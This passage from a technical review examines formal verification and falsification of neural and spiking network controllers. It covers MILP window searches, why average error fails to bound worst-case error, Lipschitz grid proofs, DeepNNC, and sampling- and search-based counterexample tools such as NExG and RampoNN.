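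The smaller cruise controller fits this explanation. Its upper bound exceeds the safe limit by 0.115 at T = 3, 0.084 at T = 4 and 0.068 at T = 5. These values are close to 0.34/T, and rounding error should shrink in proportion to 1/T. If the pattern continued, longer windows would reduce the overshoot but never eliminate it. Three points are limited evidence, but they suggest that a faster chip wouldn't solve the problem.

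The safe ranges probably contain some slack, because Gupta and colleagues computed them with POLAR-Express, a reachability tool that over-approximates a network's outputs. A spiking controller can pass if its errors near the edge are smaller than the slack, and this may be why two of them did. But the amount of slack depends on how loosely the tool bounds each network's outputs, which is an odd basis for a safety verdict. It would make more sense to decide how much error the plant can tolerate and widen the range by that amount. Step 4 lets the developer do something similar after the fact.

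### Accurate controllers that leave the safe range

Gupta and colleagues use the double pendulum, which has two outputs, to show why an accuracy check isn't enough. Suppose the MSE of each output must be at most 0.4. At T = 3 the errors are 0.36 and 0.07, so the controller meets the bound, but it can still leave its safe range. At T = 4 the errors are 0.21 and 0.04, and the solver proves the controller safe. Someone who chose the window on accuracy alone would have stopped at T = 3.

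The single pendulum shows this over many more windows. Its safe range is about −0.781 to −0.543, and it violates only the upper limit. The table lists some of these windows, with the overshoot calculated from the reported upper bounds.

| T | MSE | Overshoot above the safe limit | Time including step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0414 | 0.248 | 0.2 s |
| 7 | 0.0069 | 0.058 | 1.7 s |
| 8 | 0.0083 | 0.118 | 2.2 s |
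| 10 | 0.0070 | 0.042 | 68 s |
| 15 | 0.0034 | 0.104 | 320 s |
| 19 | 0.0010 | 0.014 | 5,674 s |
| 20 | 0.0010 | 0.032 | 9,963 s |

The MSE falls by a factor of 40 between T = 4 and T = 20, but the controller still violates its range. The overshoot shrinks overall, but the MSE predicts it poorly. At T = 15 the MSE is half its value at T = 7, while the overshoot is almost twice as large.

For the larger cruise controller, MSE falls from 0.00070 to 0.00024 between T = 3 and T = 5, while overshoot at the upper end roughly doubles, from 0.031 to 0.063. Solver time-outs may have made the later ranges too wide, which weakens this evidence.

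Some accuracy bounds are also much stricter than others. Gupta and colleagues say they chose bounds within a 1% envelope of the safe ranges, but it isn't clear what this means. The single pendulum's bound, an MSE of 0.05, corresponds to a typical error of about 0.22, and the whole safe range is only 0.24 wide, so it isn't surprising that controllers passed the accuracy check and then failed on range. The larger cruise controller also failed, even though its bound was much stricter, equivalent to a typical error of under 2% of its range.

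### Why the sampled checks cannot change the answer

The two sampled checks can safely run before the solver because they can only reject windows, and neither can reject a window that meets both requirements.

A window that fails the accuracy check is unacceptable even if the solver could prove its range safe, because accuracy is one of the requirements and Gupta and colleagues define it as the MSE on the sampled dataset. In the range check, a single output outside the safe range is a counterexample, so the solver could only confirm that the window is unsafe. Every window that passes both checks still needs a proof. A search that ran the solver on every window would return the same T, if it finished.

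The argument holds only if accuracy and the safe range are both actual requirements. Suppose a developer cared only about the safe range and used the MSE to screen out bad candidates quickly. The double pendulum is safe at T = 4, but one output has an MSE of 0.21 there, above the bound of 0.10 in the main experiment. The accuracy check would reject this window and change the result of the search to T = 6, which takes 50% longer to run.

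Step 4 complicates this slightly, because a developer may accept a window whose outputs leave the original range. That amounts to changing the requirement, which the sampled checks can't predict. A window that failed on accuracy never reaches step 4, so the developer has no chance to consider it.

### How much time the checks saved

It is hard to say how much time this saves, because Gupta and colleagues didn't run the search without the sampled checks. They avoided the solver's pass-or-fail test on 44 of 46 windows, but those tests might have been quick. For the single pendulum at T = 4, the reported time is 0.187 seconds, including the several solver calls of step 4, so a sampled check can't have saved much there. It may have saved a lot more at larger windows, although finding one bad input is often easier for a solver than proving that none exists.

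Step 4 also uses the solver, to measure how badly the failing controllers fail. These runs account for almost all of the reported computing time. They took 79,648 seconds in total, or about 22 hours, for the 23 refuted windows, compared with 3.8 seconds for the two successful searches. The longest single run took 23,919 seconds, or 6.6 hours, for the larger cruise controller at T = 4.

The number of variables doesn't explain these times well. The smaller cruise controller at T = 5 has 300 yes-or-no variables and 300 whole-number ones, the same as the double pendulum at T = 6, but it took 7,902 seconds and the double pendulum took 3.7. In step 4 the solver has to answer several questions instead of two, and they are probably harder because the search is designed to test values just above the true maximum, where a solver can discard the fewest combinations early.

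A developer who doesn't need a tight range for every window can avoid most of this, for example by postponing step 4 until the search has failed and then running it only for the most promising window. For the single pendulum, running step 4 at T = 20 alone would have taken 2.8 hours instead of 7.8. The sampled outputs also give a lower bound on the overshoot without extra computation, and that bound may be enough to rule out a window.

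### Other work on verifying spiking networks

Early formal models of spiking networks were mostly about biology. *Spiking Neural Networks modelled as Timed Automata with parameter learning* (De Maria, Di Giusto and Laversa, 2018) represents each neuron as a timed automaton, a state machine with clocks. A program called a model checker can then explore every state a network of these automata can reach. *Modelling and Verifying Neuronal Archetypes in Rocq* (2025) uses a proof assistant, software that checks each step of a mathematical proof, to prove properties of small circuits of neurons.

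*Model based verification of spiking neural networks in cyber physical systems* (Pradhan, King and colleagues, 2023) applied timed automata to control. Its two case studies were a PID controller (a standard type of feedback controller) and a car-following controller. According to Gupta and colleagues, Pradhan and colleagues acknowledged that the method scales poorly and proposed statistical verification as an alternative.

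The MILP encoding above builds on *SMT-Based Modeling and Verification of Spiking Neural Networks* (Banerjee, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023), which encodes spiking classifiers for Z3, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. An SMT solver decides whether a logical formula containing arithmetic has a solution. Gupta and colleagues say the SMT approach failed to scale to the larger networks used as controllers, but they give no timings.

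The most striking speed-up since then came from doing without a solver. Seong, Kim and Ko (2024), in *Towards Efficient Formal Verification of Spiking Neural Network*, study classifiers of small images in which each pixel sends exactly one spike, and brighter pixels send it earlier. They ask whether an attacker could change the classification by shifting the spikes by a total of at most Δ time steps. They first gave this problem to the solver Z3, and then wrote a program that generates every allowed input and runs the network on it.

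For networks with 20 hidden neurons, 5 time steps and Δ = 1, Z3 took about 17,000 seconds on average to prove that a handwritten digit's classification couldn't change. The direct search took 0.17 seconds. Both methods found the same number of robust images among the 14 tested.

The direct search is a proof because it runs the network on every allowed input. This is feasible because spike times are whole numbers. An image with 784 pixels has at most 1,569 allowed versions when Δ = 1, including the original. When Δ = 2 there are up to 1.2 million, and the average search time on a network with 512 hidden neurons and 256 time steps rises from 5 seconds to about half an hour. A pendulum controller's inputs are real numbers, so there are far too many to try.

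Z3's solving time grew exponentially with the number of time steps, even though adding steps hardly changes the number of allowed inputs. Seong and colleagues attribute this to the solver's failure to narrow the search. Gurobi works differently from Z3, so the same may not be true of the controllers above, but extra time steps seem to add variables much faster than they add real possibilities.

*Modeling and Verification of Sigma Delta Neural Networks using Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (Das, Banerjee and Mohalik, 2025) extends SMT verification to sigma-delta networks, whose neurons send only the changes in their values from one step to the next. This saves computation on video, where consecutive frames are similar. Das, Banerjee and Mohalik believe theirs is the first formal verification framework for such networks, and they tested it on sequences of handwritten digits. Das's master's dissertation,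 *Modeling and Verification of Sigma Delta Neural Networks* (2025), adds interval bounds to speed up the solver. It also proposes a way to verify a sigma-delta version of PilotNet, a network that predicts steering angles from camera images, by first trying to verify a simplified network with some neurons removed and putting neurons back if the proof fails.

Other researchers have modelled neurons that fire with some probability. *Probabilistic Modeling of Spiking Neural Networks with Contract-Based Verification* (2025) translates networks of these neurons into Markov chains, which a model checker can analyse. *A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the number of states explodes as networks grow, both in this work and in the earlier timed automata. It therefore merges states into groups and analyses the smaller model.

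Control theorists are trying to avoid the problem by designing spiking controllers with mathematical guarantees. *Emulation-based Neuromorphic Control for the Stabilization of LTI Systems* (2025) concerns plants with linear equations that don't change over time. It proves an approximation property for a pair of spiking neurons and uses it to link each neuron to a ReLU node in an ordinary network. *Robust stabilization with spiking neuronal communication* (2026) converts each measured signal into spikes for the controller using two neurons, one for the signal's positive part and one for its negative part. These guarantees concern the stability of the closed loop, which the window search doesn't address, but they apply to controllers designed for the purpose, not to an arbitrary trained network converted to a spiking one.

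## What average accuracy says about the worst case

The toy controller c(x) = 0.5x + ReLU(60(x − 0.99)) differs from its reference only in the last hundredth of the input range, where the error climbs in a straight line from 0 to 0.6. If inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the MSE is the integral of the squared error from 0.99 to 1:

MSE = ∫ (60(x − 0.99))² dx = 3600 · 0.01³/3 = 0.0012

The square root of this, a typical error in the units of the output, is about 0.035. The largest error is 17 times that.

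Trained networks can also have a largest error far above their average error. In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) fitted a network to 1,000 samples of a wavy function of one variable. The network's average error was 0.0028, and its largest was 0.19, 68 times as large.

What a developer can infer about the worst case from an average depends on what else they know about the controller.

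### How common large errors can be

One bound needs no further knowledge at all. Every input with an error of at least t has a squared error of at least t². If such inputs make up a share p of all inputs, the MSE is at least p·t², and so

p ≤ MSE/t²

The reference in the toy example never exceeds 0.5, so only an error above 0.5 can break the limit of 1. By the bound, errors that large occur on at most 0.0012/0.25 = 0.48% of inputs, and the actual share is 0.17%.

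A low mean squared error (MSE) limits how common large errors are, but not how large they get. An error that climbs linearly from 0 to 6 over the last 0.0001 of the range has an MSE of 0.0012, and so does one that climbs from 0 to 60 over the last millionth.

The bound also becomes useless when the tolerance is close to the typical error. The single pendulum at T = 20 overshoots its limit by 0.032, and the bound allows errors of that size on 98% of inputs. The share p applies only to the distribution used to compute the MSE. A closed loop doesn't draw its inputs from that distribution, so it could spend much of its time on the 0.17% of inputs with large errors.

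### Adding a limit on the slope

A narrow spike needs a steep slope, so a limit on the slope also limits the spike. A Lipschitz constant L for the error e is a number for which

|e(x) − e(y)| ≤ L·|x − y| for all inputs x and y

In the toy example, L = 60. A developer who has a separate constant for each controller can add the two, which gives 60.5 + 0.5 = 61 here. *Convex Regression at Scale* (2026) adds constants in this way to bound the error of a fitted function.

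Suppose the largest error is K and occurs at the edge of the range, x = 1. At a distance s from the peak, the error is still at least K − L·s. It therefore takes a distance of at least K/L to fall to zero, and over that distance the squared error adds up to at least

∫ (K − L·s)² ds, from s = 0 to K/L, = K³/(3L)

The MSE can't be smaller than this, which means that

K ≤ (3·L·MSE)^(1/3)

For the toy this gives (3 · 60 · 0.0012)^(1/3) = 0.216^(1/3) = 0.6, exactly the true value. The match is exact because the toy's error falls from its peak as fast as L allows and is zero everywhere else. A peak in the middle of the range would have a slope on both sides and need a larger MSE for the same height, so the edge is the worst case. (The formula assumes that K/L is no more than the width of the range.)

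With more inputs, a spike takes up a much smaller share of the input space. Let d inputs each run from 0 to 1, and measure the distance between two points by the largest change in any single input. A spike in a corner then fills a box of side K/L, which is a fraction (K/L)ᵈ of the volume. The same calculation gives

K ≤ (½(d + 1)(d + 2) · Lᵈ · MSE)^(1/(d+2))

The exponent is the main problem because, to halve the limit on the largest error, a developer has to cut the MSE by a factor of 8 with one input, 64 with four, and 16,384 with twelve. The table shows the effect for L = 60.

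| Inputs | Limit on the largest error if the MSE is 0.0012 | MSE needed to keep every error within 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | 2.3 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 4 | 7.8 | 8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 12 | 29 | 3 × 10⁻²⁸ |

With 12 inputs, the typical error would have to be far below the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic.

A better proof wouldn't strengthen this inequality much, because its exponent can't be improved, as an example in *Long Time Behavior of First Order Mean Field Games on Euclidean Space* (2018) shows. Mathematicians use versions of the inequality in several fields, with different constants but the same exponent. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (Finlay, Calder and colleagues, 2018) gives explicit constants for each dimension. *Convergence of kernel and neural-network methods for Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations on unbounded domains*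 (Nakano, 2026) proves the inequality for boxes and applies it to approximate solutions of the equation that defines optimal control.

### The sampled MSE is only an estimate

Both bounds require the true MSE over all inputs, but an accuracy check measures the MSE only on a sample. A bound computed from the sampled MSE can be false. Among the toy example's 100 evenly spaced test inputs, only x = 0.995 has an error, of 0.3. The sampled MSE is therefore 0.09/100 = 0.0009, and the formula gives a limit of 0.545 on an error that reaches 0.6.

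Random inputs can do worse. A random sample of 100 inputs has a 37% chance of including none from the last hundredth of the range, in which case the sampled MSE and the limit are both 0. With 5,000 random inputs, the number Gupta and colleagues used, the sampled MSE would typically be off by about a fifth. A statistical margin can account for this error, but the resulting limit holds only with some level of confidence.

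### Turning samples into a proof

A Lipschitz constant L is more useful when applied to the individual samples. If every input lies within a distance δ of a tested point, its output can exceed the output at that point by at most L·δ. Adding L·δ to the largest sampled output therefore gives an upper limit for every input, which makes the sampled check a proof.

Every input in the toy example is within 0.005 of one of the 100 tested inputs. The controller has a Lipschitz constant of 60.5, so the allowance for untested inputs is 60.5 × 0.005 = 0.3025. Adding this to the largest sampled output, 0.7975, gives 1.1, which is the true maximum. The 100 runs seemed to leave a healthy margin, but they would no longer pass with this allowance included.

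A finer grid needs a smaller allowance. To reduce the allowance to 0.05 with L = 60, every input value must be within 1/1200 of a grid point, so the points can be 1/600 apart and 600 of them cover one input. The cruise controller's braking scenario varies three inputs, so it would need 216 million points, which would take under four minutes at a million runs a second. Four inputs would need 600⁴ points, or about 1.3 × 10¹¹, and take 36 hours at the same rate. Twelve inputs would need about 2 × 10³³ points.

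Several methods for learned controllers use this kind of proof. *Learning Tube-Certified Control using Robust Contraction Metrics* (2023) proves that a quantity is negative everywhere by checking that it is below −L·τ at every grid point, where τ is the grid distance. One reason for using this method is that solver-based methods are limited to small networks or particular architectures. *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2022) also checks a slightly stricter condition at grid points, for plants with random disturbances.

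The required margin grows when the condition involves the whole loop. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) checks a function B that separates safe states from unsafe ones, and one of its conditions needs a margin of

τ · L_B · (1 + L_f · (1 + L_π))

where L_B, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of B, the plant and the controller. Since the constants multiply, a steep controller on a sensitive plant needs a much finer grid than either would alone.

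If we can only run the network and see its outputs, choosing test points more cleverly can't avoid exponential growth with the input dimension d in the worst case. Berner and colleagues prove that any method that reconstructs every ReLU network of a given size to within ε at every input needs a number of samples that grows at least like (1/ε)ᵈ, even if it chooses each sample based on the previous results. This is because, as in the toy example, the network can contain a spike that fits between the samples. For 15 inputs, 7 layers, weights of up to 2 and ε = 1/1024, the required number of samples exceeds the estimated number of atoms in the universe. If a small average error were enough, the number would only have to grow polynomially with d.

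The theorem only needs one bad network in the class, so it doesn't show that most controllers have such spikes. It also doesn't apply to a verifier that reads the weights. Sampling may miss a spike between two samples, but some neuron has to switch on to produce it, and a verifier can find that neuron.

### Searching adaptively with DeepNNC

A uniform grid puts most of its points where they aren't needed. The error is zero over most of the toy's range, and widely spaced points are enough to show that it stays below 0.6 there. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (Zhang, Ruan and Xu, 2023) introduces DeepNNC, a tool that applies this idea to closed loops. It treats the state at a chosen time as a function of the starting state and searches for the function's smallest and largest values. *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang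 and Kwiatkowska, 2018) had used a similar search on networks alone.

To find the smallest value for one uncertain input, DeepNNC runs the loop at both ends, a and b, of an interval. If the results are φ₁ and φ₂ and the slope is at most l, the function can't go below

R = (φ₁ + φ₂)/2 − l·(b − a)/2

anywhere in between. The search takes the interval with the lowest R, runs the loop at the point where that value would occur, and splits the interval there. It stops once the smallest value it has found is within a tolerance ε of the lowest R. With the correct slope of 60 and a tolerance of 0.05, the same procedure finds the toy's largest error in 65 runs, compared with 600 for the grid.

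For several inputs, DeepNNC nests the searches, so each trial value of one input requires a complete search over the rest. If each search over a single input takes k runs, searching over d inputs takes about kᵈ runs. A grid needs more runs because it has more than k points per input, but the number of runs still grows exponentially with d in both methods.

Zhang and colleagues tested DeepNNC on six benchmarks, each with four controllers that used different activation functions. DeepNNC took between 0.42 and 3.69 seconds per controller. On average, it was 768 times faster than ReachNN*, 56 times faster than Verisig 2.0 and 37 times faster than Sherlock, three tools that compute over-approximations of the reachable set. In the most extreme case, ReachNN* took 13,350 seconds and DeepNNC took 3.62.

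Its computed sets were smaller than those of the other tools, but still larger than the set of states that 1,000 simulated runs reached. Zhang and colleagues call the difference slight, but by their figures the computed sets had 1.8 to 2.7 times the area of the simulated sets in five cases and 26 times the area in the sixth.

The method requires a Lipschitz continuous plant and controller, and a box of starting states. It doesn't require access to the network's internals, so it can handle many activation functions. The number of uncertain inputs still limits it. In a case study of an aircraft with six uncertain starting values, Zhang and colleagues shrank the range of each from [0, 1] to [0.9, 1], which leaves a millionth of the original volume. This small part was enough to show that the aircraft was unsafe, but a proof of safety would have had to cover the whole starting set.

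A more serious problem is that DeepNNC estimates the slope l rather than computing a proven bound for it. It takes the steepest slope between neighbouring points it has already tested and multiplies it by a factor greater than 1. Zhang and colleagues claim that the method is sound even if the search stops early, but their proof assumes that l is at least as large as the true slope, and they argue for this only in the limit of infinitely many points. Suppose the toy's error were a narrow spike around x = 0.3 and zero elsewhere. The error would be 0 at both ends of the range, so the estimated slope would also be 0. By the published formula, the search would stop after two runs and report a largest error of 0.

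DeepNNC is therefore better described as an efficient sampled search than as formal verification. The speed comparison is also less impressive than it looks, because the slower tools were meant to prove something stronger.

### Where a trustworthy Lipschitz constant comes from

The slope between two samples can't exceed the true Lipschitz constant, so an estimate based on such slopes can be too low, which is unsafe, but never too high. For the toy controller, the steepest slope between neighbouring test inputs is 30.5, half the true value. Using 30.5 gives an allowance of 0.1525 on the 100-point grid and an upper limit of 0.95, so the check wrongly certifies an unsafe controller as safe.

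The alternative is to compute a bound from the weights. The simplest method multiplies the largest amplification of each layer. The toy's first layer can amplify a change by 60 and its second by 1.5, which gives a bound of 90, while the true constant is 60.5. The gap can be much larger in deep networks. Finlay and colleagues got bounds between 10¹² and 10²³ by this method for image classifiers, while the steepest gradients they found on test images were at most 14. They warn that the steepest gradient on the training data can be a "gross underestimate", though they call their own sampled figures accurate. The true constants could be anywhere between the sampled figures and the bounds. An L that is ten times too large requires 10ᵈ times as many grid points.

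For closed loops, the proven bound can also grow with every step. Zhang and colleagues derive a bound that grows by a factor of (1 + L_u·L_π·h)·exp(L_x·h) at each control step of length h, where L_u and L_x measure the plant's sensitivity to the command and to the state. For the earlier example of a position steered by u = −x ten times a second, the factor is 1.1. Interval analysis produced the same growth because neither calculation uses the fact that the command always opposes the state. This growth may be why DeepNNC estimates the slope.

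Tighter certified constants take more computation. *ReachLipBnB* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2022) solves a convex optimisation problem in advance to bound the network's slope in the directions that matter, then splits the input set until the result is precise enough. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) gets tighter constants by giving each input and neuron its own weight when measuring distance.

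Another option is to build the Lipschitz constant into the network. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) does this for a network that serves as a stability certificate, then verifies it by branch and bound on a graphics processor. That network's constant doesn't need to be estimated, but only developers who can choose the architecture before training can use this method.

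A solver can also find the largest error without a Lipschitz constant. Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, encode the network and its reference controller together as a MILP and search for the input where they differ most. If the reference controller can tolerate disturbances up to a known size, and the largest error is within that size, the closed loop with the network is stable. An MSE can't support this argument, because the argument fails if even one error exceeds the tolerated size.

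### Spiking controllers have no Lipschitz constant

Gupta and colleagues use spiking neurons that round down, so a tiny change in the input can make a spike jump from 4 to 5. A function with such a jump has no finite Lipschitz constant L, so the formula linking MSE to the largest error, the grid proof and DeepNNC don't apply to their controllers. Only the bound MSE/t² still holds.

For a network with one hidden layer and no leak, a developer can bound the worst-case error without samples. Each hidden neuron's rounding error is less than 1/T, so the controller's output differs from the original network's by less than the sum of the absolute output weights divided by T. The developer can prove a range for the original ReLU network, which does have a Lipschitz constant, and widen it by this amount. The bound does not apply as it stands to networks with more hidden layers, where inputs fluctuate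 from step to step.

### Controllers that finite testing can cover completely

Sometimes the set of possible inputs is small enough to test in full, as it was for the image classifiers whose spike times Seong and colleagues enumerated. A controller that reads two 8-bit sensors can receive only 65,536 different inputs. Four such sensors give 4.3 billion, which would take 72 minutes to test at a million runs a second. The result is a proof if the test uses the same arithmetic as the deployed controller and the sensor readings reach the network directly. A filter that averages several readings would create inputs that the test did not cover.

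Knowing the function's form can have the same effect. Berner and colleagues note that m samples exactly determine a polynomial in one variable of degree less than m, so four samples are enough for a cubic. Ordinary neural networks lack this property.

The most useful case for control may be a monotone response, where the output never falls as an input rises. The smallest output is then at the bottom of the input range and the largest at the top. The toy controller is monotone, so two runs, at 0 and 1, give its extreme outputs of 0 and 1.1, including the worst case that 100 runs missed. With several inputs, two runs are still enough if the developer knows whether each input raises or lowers the output. If the directions are fixed but unknown, the extremes are still at corners of the input box, which has 2ᵈ corners for d inputs.

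The developer has to know that the response is monotone, and rising samples don't prove it. One way to guarantee it is to train a ReLU network with no negative weights. The network stays monotone when converted to a spiking network if the neurons don't leak, because rounding down never reverses the order of two numbers.

However, a monotone controller doesn't make a whole run monotone. If the controller overcorrects, a car that starts further to the left of its lane can end up further to the right one step later, so testing the extreme starting positions may miss the worst run.

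## Searching for violations by sampling

If a share v of the allowed inputs breaks the safe range, one random sample misses the violation with probability 1 − v. The chance that N independent samples include at least one violation is therefore

1 − (1 − v)ᴺ

The toy controller c(x) = 0.5x + ReLU(60(x − 0.99)) breaks its limit for x above 0.99835, so v is about 0.00165. A check with 100 random samples finds the violation 15% of the time, and one with 500 finds it 56% of the time. With 5,000 samples, the check misses it about once in 4,000 trials. Gupta and colleagues use 500 samples in their range check. If it also used the 5,000 samples from their accuracy check, it would almost certainly find a violation of this size.

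A developer needs about 3/v random samples for a 95% chance of finding a violation, where v is the probability that a single sample is a violation. If v is one in a million, that means 3 million samples, which take 3 seconds at a million network runs a second. But if each sample is a simulation of the whole closed loop, they take over 8 hours at 100 simulations a second.

The number of inputs doesn't appear in the formula. A violation that covers 1% of the input space is equally easy to find with one input or with twelve, whereas a grid proof needs exponentially more points as inputs are added. The difficulty is that v often shrinks as the number of inputs grows. Suppose a controller fails only when several inputs are all in the top tenth of their ranges:

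| Inputs that must be extreme together | v | Chance that 500 samples find it | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | almost 100% | 29 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 99% | 299 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 39% | 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 5% | 30,000 |
| 6 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.05% | 3 million |
| 12 | 10⁻¹² | 1 in 2 billion | 3 × 10¹² |

The runs in the last row would take 35 days at a million per second. Testing the 4,096 corners of the input box would find the same violation almost instantly, because one corner has all twelve inputs at their maximum. Adding the corners to any random sample is therefore worthwhile when there are few enough to test.

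The violations that Gupta and colleagues found probably covered a much larger share of the inputs than in the toy example. With 500 samples, they found violations in all 23 windows that failed on range. If each violation had covered only 0.1% of the inputs, the chance of finding all 23 would have been about one in two billion, assuming fresh samples for each window.

### Following the slope

Unlike random sampling, a directed search uses each result to choose the next input. The simplest version follows the gradient, the direction in which the output rises fastest. It moves the input a little in that direction, brings it back into the allowed range if necessary, and repeats.

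On the toy controller, this works from every starting point. If the search moves by 0.2 times the slope, it reaches x = 1, where the output is 1.1, in at most ten moves. At x = 0.3, for example, the slope is 0.5, so each move is 0.1 and the search takes seven moves.

However, a search that maximises the error against the reference would make no progress from most starting points, because the error and its slope are both zero over 99% of the range.

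The output can also slope the wrong way. Consider

c(x) = 0.5 − 0.5x + ReLU(110(x − 0.99))

This controller also reaches 1.1 at x = 1, and it breaks the limit on about 0.09% of inputs. A search that starts below 0.99 moves down to x = 0 and stops there with an output of 0.5, so only starts above 0.99 lead to the violation. The detection formula still applies, but v becomes the share of starting points that lead to a violation, which is 1% here.

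A search from 100 random starts would succeed 63% of the time, compared with 9% for 100 plain samples. But the search also runs the network after every move, about 650 runs in total, and 650 plain samples would succeed 45% of the time. Computing a gradient takes roughly as much computation as another run, which more than cancels the search's remaining advantage. Directed search is very effective when the output slopes towards the violation, but may be no better than random sampling when it doesn't.

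Spiking controllers need a different approach because their outputs change only in jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. One option is to follow the gradient of the original ReLU network and run the spiking version at the points this search reaches. Another is to search without gradients. Simulated annealing, for example, makes a small random change to the input and keeps it if the output gets closer to the limit. It sometimes keeps changes that make the result worse, though less often as the search goes on, which helps it escape dead ends such as x = 0 above. Genetic algorithms keep the best inputs found so far, then combine and alter them.

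### Scoring a whole run

Searching for a violation in a closed loop requires a number, called the robustness score, that measures how close a whole run came to failing. The score is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it breaks it. For the cruise controller, the score could be the smallest value of the actual gap minus the required gap over the 50 control steps. A run in which this difference falls to 1.2 metres but no lower would then score 1.2. Falsification tools such as S-TaLiRo look for a starting state, and sometimes a sequence of disturbances, that makes the score negative.

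More complicated requirements combine simple scores. If two conditions must both hold, the combined score is the smaller of the two, and if either is enough, it is the larger. If a condition must hold throughout a run, the score is the smallest value at any moment. One requirement that Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry (2025), in *RampoNN*, apply to a car engine is that, for 30 seconds, either the speed stays below 100 mph or the engine stays below 4,300 rpm. Either condition is enough at any given moment, so the score is

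minimum over time of max(100 − speed, 4300 − rpm)

Such a score can guide the search poorly because its terms have different units. At 60 mph and 3,000 rpm, the two terms are 40 and 1,300, so the score is 1,300. A small change in road speed doesn't affect the score until the engine comes within 40 rpm of its limit. Dividing each term by its typical range would let the search respond to both variables earlier.

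### NExG step by step

*NExG* (Goyal, Dewaskar and Duggirala, 2022) guides the search by estimating how the starting state must change to produce a desired change later in the run, a relation it calls inverse sensitivity. In the earlier example of a position steered by u = −x ten times a second, the position after one second is about 0.35 times the starting position, so moving the later position by 0.1 requires moving the start by about 0.29. Most loops have no such simple formula, so *NExG* trains a second neural network to predict the direction of the change.

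The training data comes from 40 random starting states and ten close neighbours of each. By comparing neighbouring runs, the network learns which differences at the start lead to which differences later. The search then works as follows:

1. Simulate a run from a random allowed start.
2. Pick a target state inside the unsafe region. Within the time interval that the requirement covers, find the moment when the run comes closest to the target.
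3. Use the trained network to estimate how to change the start so that the state at that moment moves halfway to the target. Apply the change, then estimate and apply a second change for the same distance. If the start leaves the allowed set, move it to the nearest allowed point.
4. Simulate the loop from the new start. If the run enters the unsafe region, report it as a counterexample. Otherwise go back to step 3 with the new run, up to a limit of 50 simulations.

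If the predictions were perfect and the start stayed within the allowed set, the two half-steps would land exactly on the target. The search repeats the simulations to correct prediction errors. Goyal and colleagues prove that the search gets within a certain distance of its target if the loop is regular enough and the predictions are accurate enough, but they warn that it can fail badly on chaotic systems.

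The table compares NExG with S-TaLiRo on 13 systems with neural network controllers. It gives the range of the average number of simulations per search. S-TaLiRo was limited to 100 simulations on these systems.

| State variables | Systems | S-TaLiRo | NExG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 to 24 | 3 to 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 20 to 39 | 3 to 17 |
| 4 | 5 | 76 to 98 | 3 to 22 |

S-TaLiRo often reached its limit on the four-variable systems, and its average final score was on the safe side in all five, so many of its searches must have failed. These systems may be hard because random runs rarely enter the unsafe region. In several of the systems, each variable starts within a range 0.5 wide, and the unsafe region is a box 0.05 wide. If the loop neither spread the runs apart nor drew them together, a random run would have roughly a 1% chance of being inside the box at a given moment with two variables,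 and a 0.01% chance with four.

The comparison leaves out the 440 simulations and 8 to 14 minutes that NExG needs for training. In the four-variable systems where NExG saves the most, it saves about 92 simulations per search and makes up for the training simulations after five searches. In one two-variable system, this takes 110 searches. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may seem unfair, but argue that the network learns a general property of the loop, which a developer can reuse for other requirements. This is a good reason to use NExG for repeated searches on the same loop, but not for a single check.

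S-TaLiRo is a guided search, so these figures also don't measure the gain over plain random sampling. The two tools may work best together. In one case, S-TaLiRo found no counterexample in 100 simulations. Goyal and colleagues then gave NExG the run that had come closest to a violation, and NExG found a counterexample on its fourth simulation.

### Narrowing the search with computed bounds

RampoNN uses formal bounds to decide where falsification is worthwhile. Tsujio and colleagues apply it to ordinary control programs and use a neural network to model the plant. Bounds could guide falsification of neural controllers in the same way, but the paper does not test this.

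A control program with k branches can follow kᴴ sequences of branches over H control steps. For an engine controller with four branches, that is about a million sequences in ten steps. RampoNN bounds the robustness score for all runs that begin with the same few branches. If the lower bound is positive, it discards every sequence that begins that way. It then uses S-TaLiRo to search the remaining sequences.

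Tsujio and colleagues report that this speeds up the search by as much as 98.27%. If that figure is a reduction in time, the search is up to 58 times faster. S-TaLiRo alone found none of the deeply nested failures within three hours. However, the aim was to list every vulnerable sequence, and S-TaLiRo seems to have searched each sequence separately. With a million sequences, three hours allows about 0.01 seconds for each, so the result is weak evidence about how long S-TaLiRo would take to find a single failure.

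The method also depends on tight bounds. When Tsujio and colleagues modelled the plant with ReLU networks, RampoNN could discard almost nothing and the search timed out. They got better results from networks with polynomial activation functions. For their largest engine model, the computed set had about 20 times the volume of the set that random samples reached, compared with about 18,700 times for a ReLU network with the same layers.

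In a demonstration of how developers might use the tool, it found a failure in a simple engine controller in 40 seconds. After a repair, it took about a minute to find a new failure that the repair had introduced. After a second repair, a 17-minute analysis found no failures. This result is not a complete proof, because the tool relied on S-TaLiRo's random search for the remaining sequences.

### Quick attacks before a proof

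Tools in the VNN-COMP competition benefit from looking for counterexamples early, because a valid counterexample earns 10 points, the same as a proof, and is often much quicker to find. Kaulen and colleagues report that NNV tests a fixed number of samples in each problem before attempting reachability analysis. If the samples all pass, it starts with a coarse approximation and moves to more precise methods only if needed. Among the 2026 entrants, ACT combines several falsification methods, including one based on random optimisation.

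When two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce a valid input, and an incorrect result costs 150 points.

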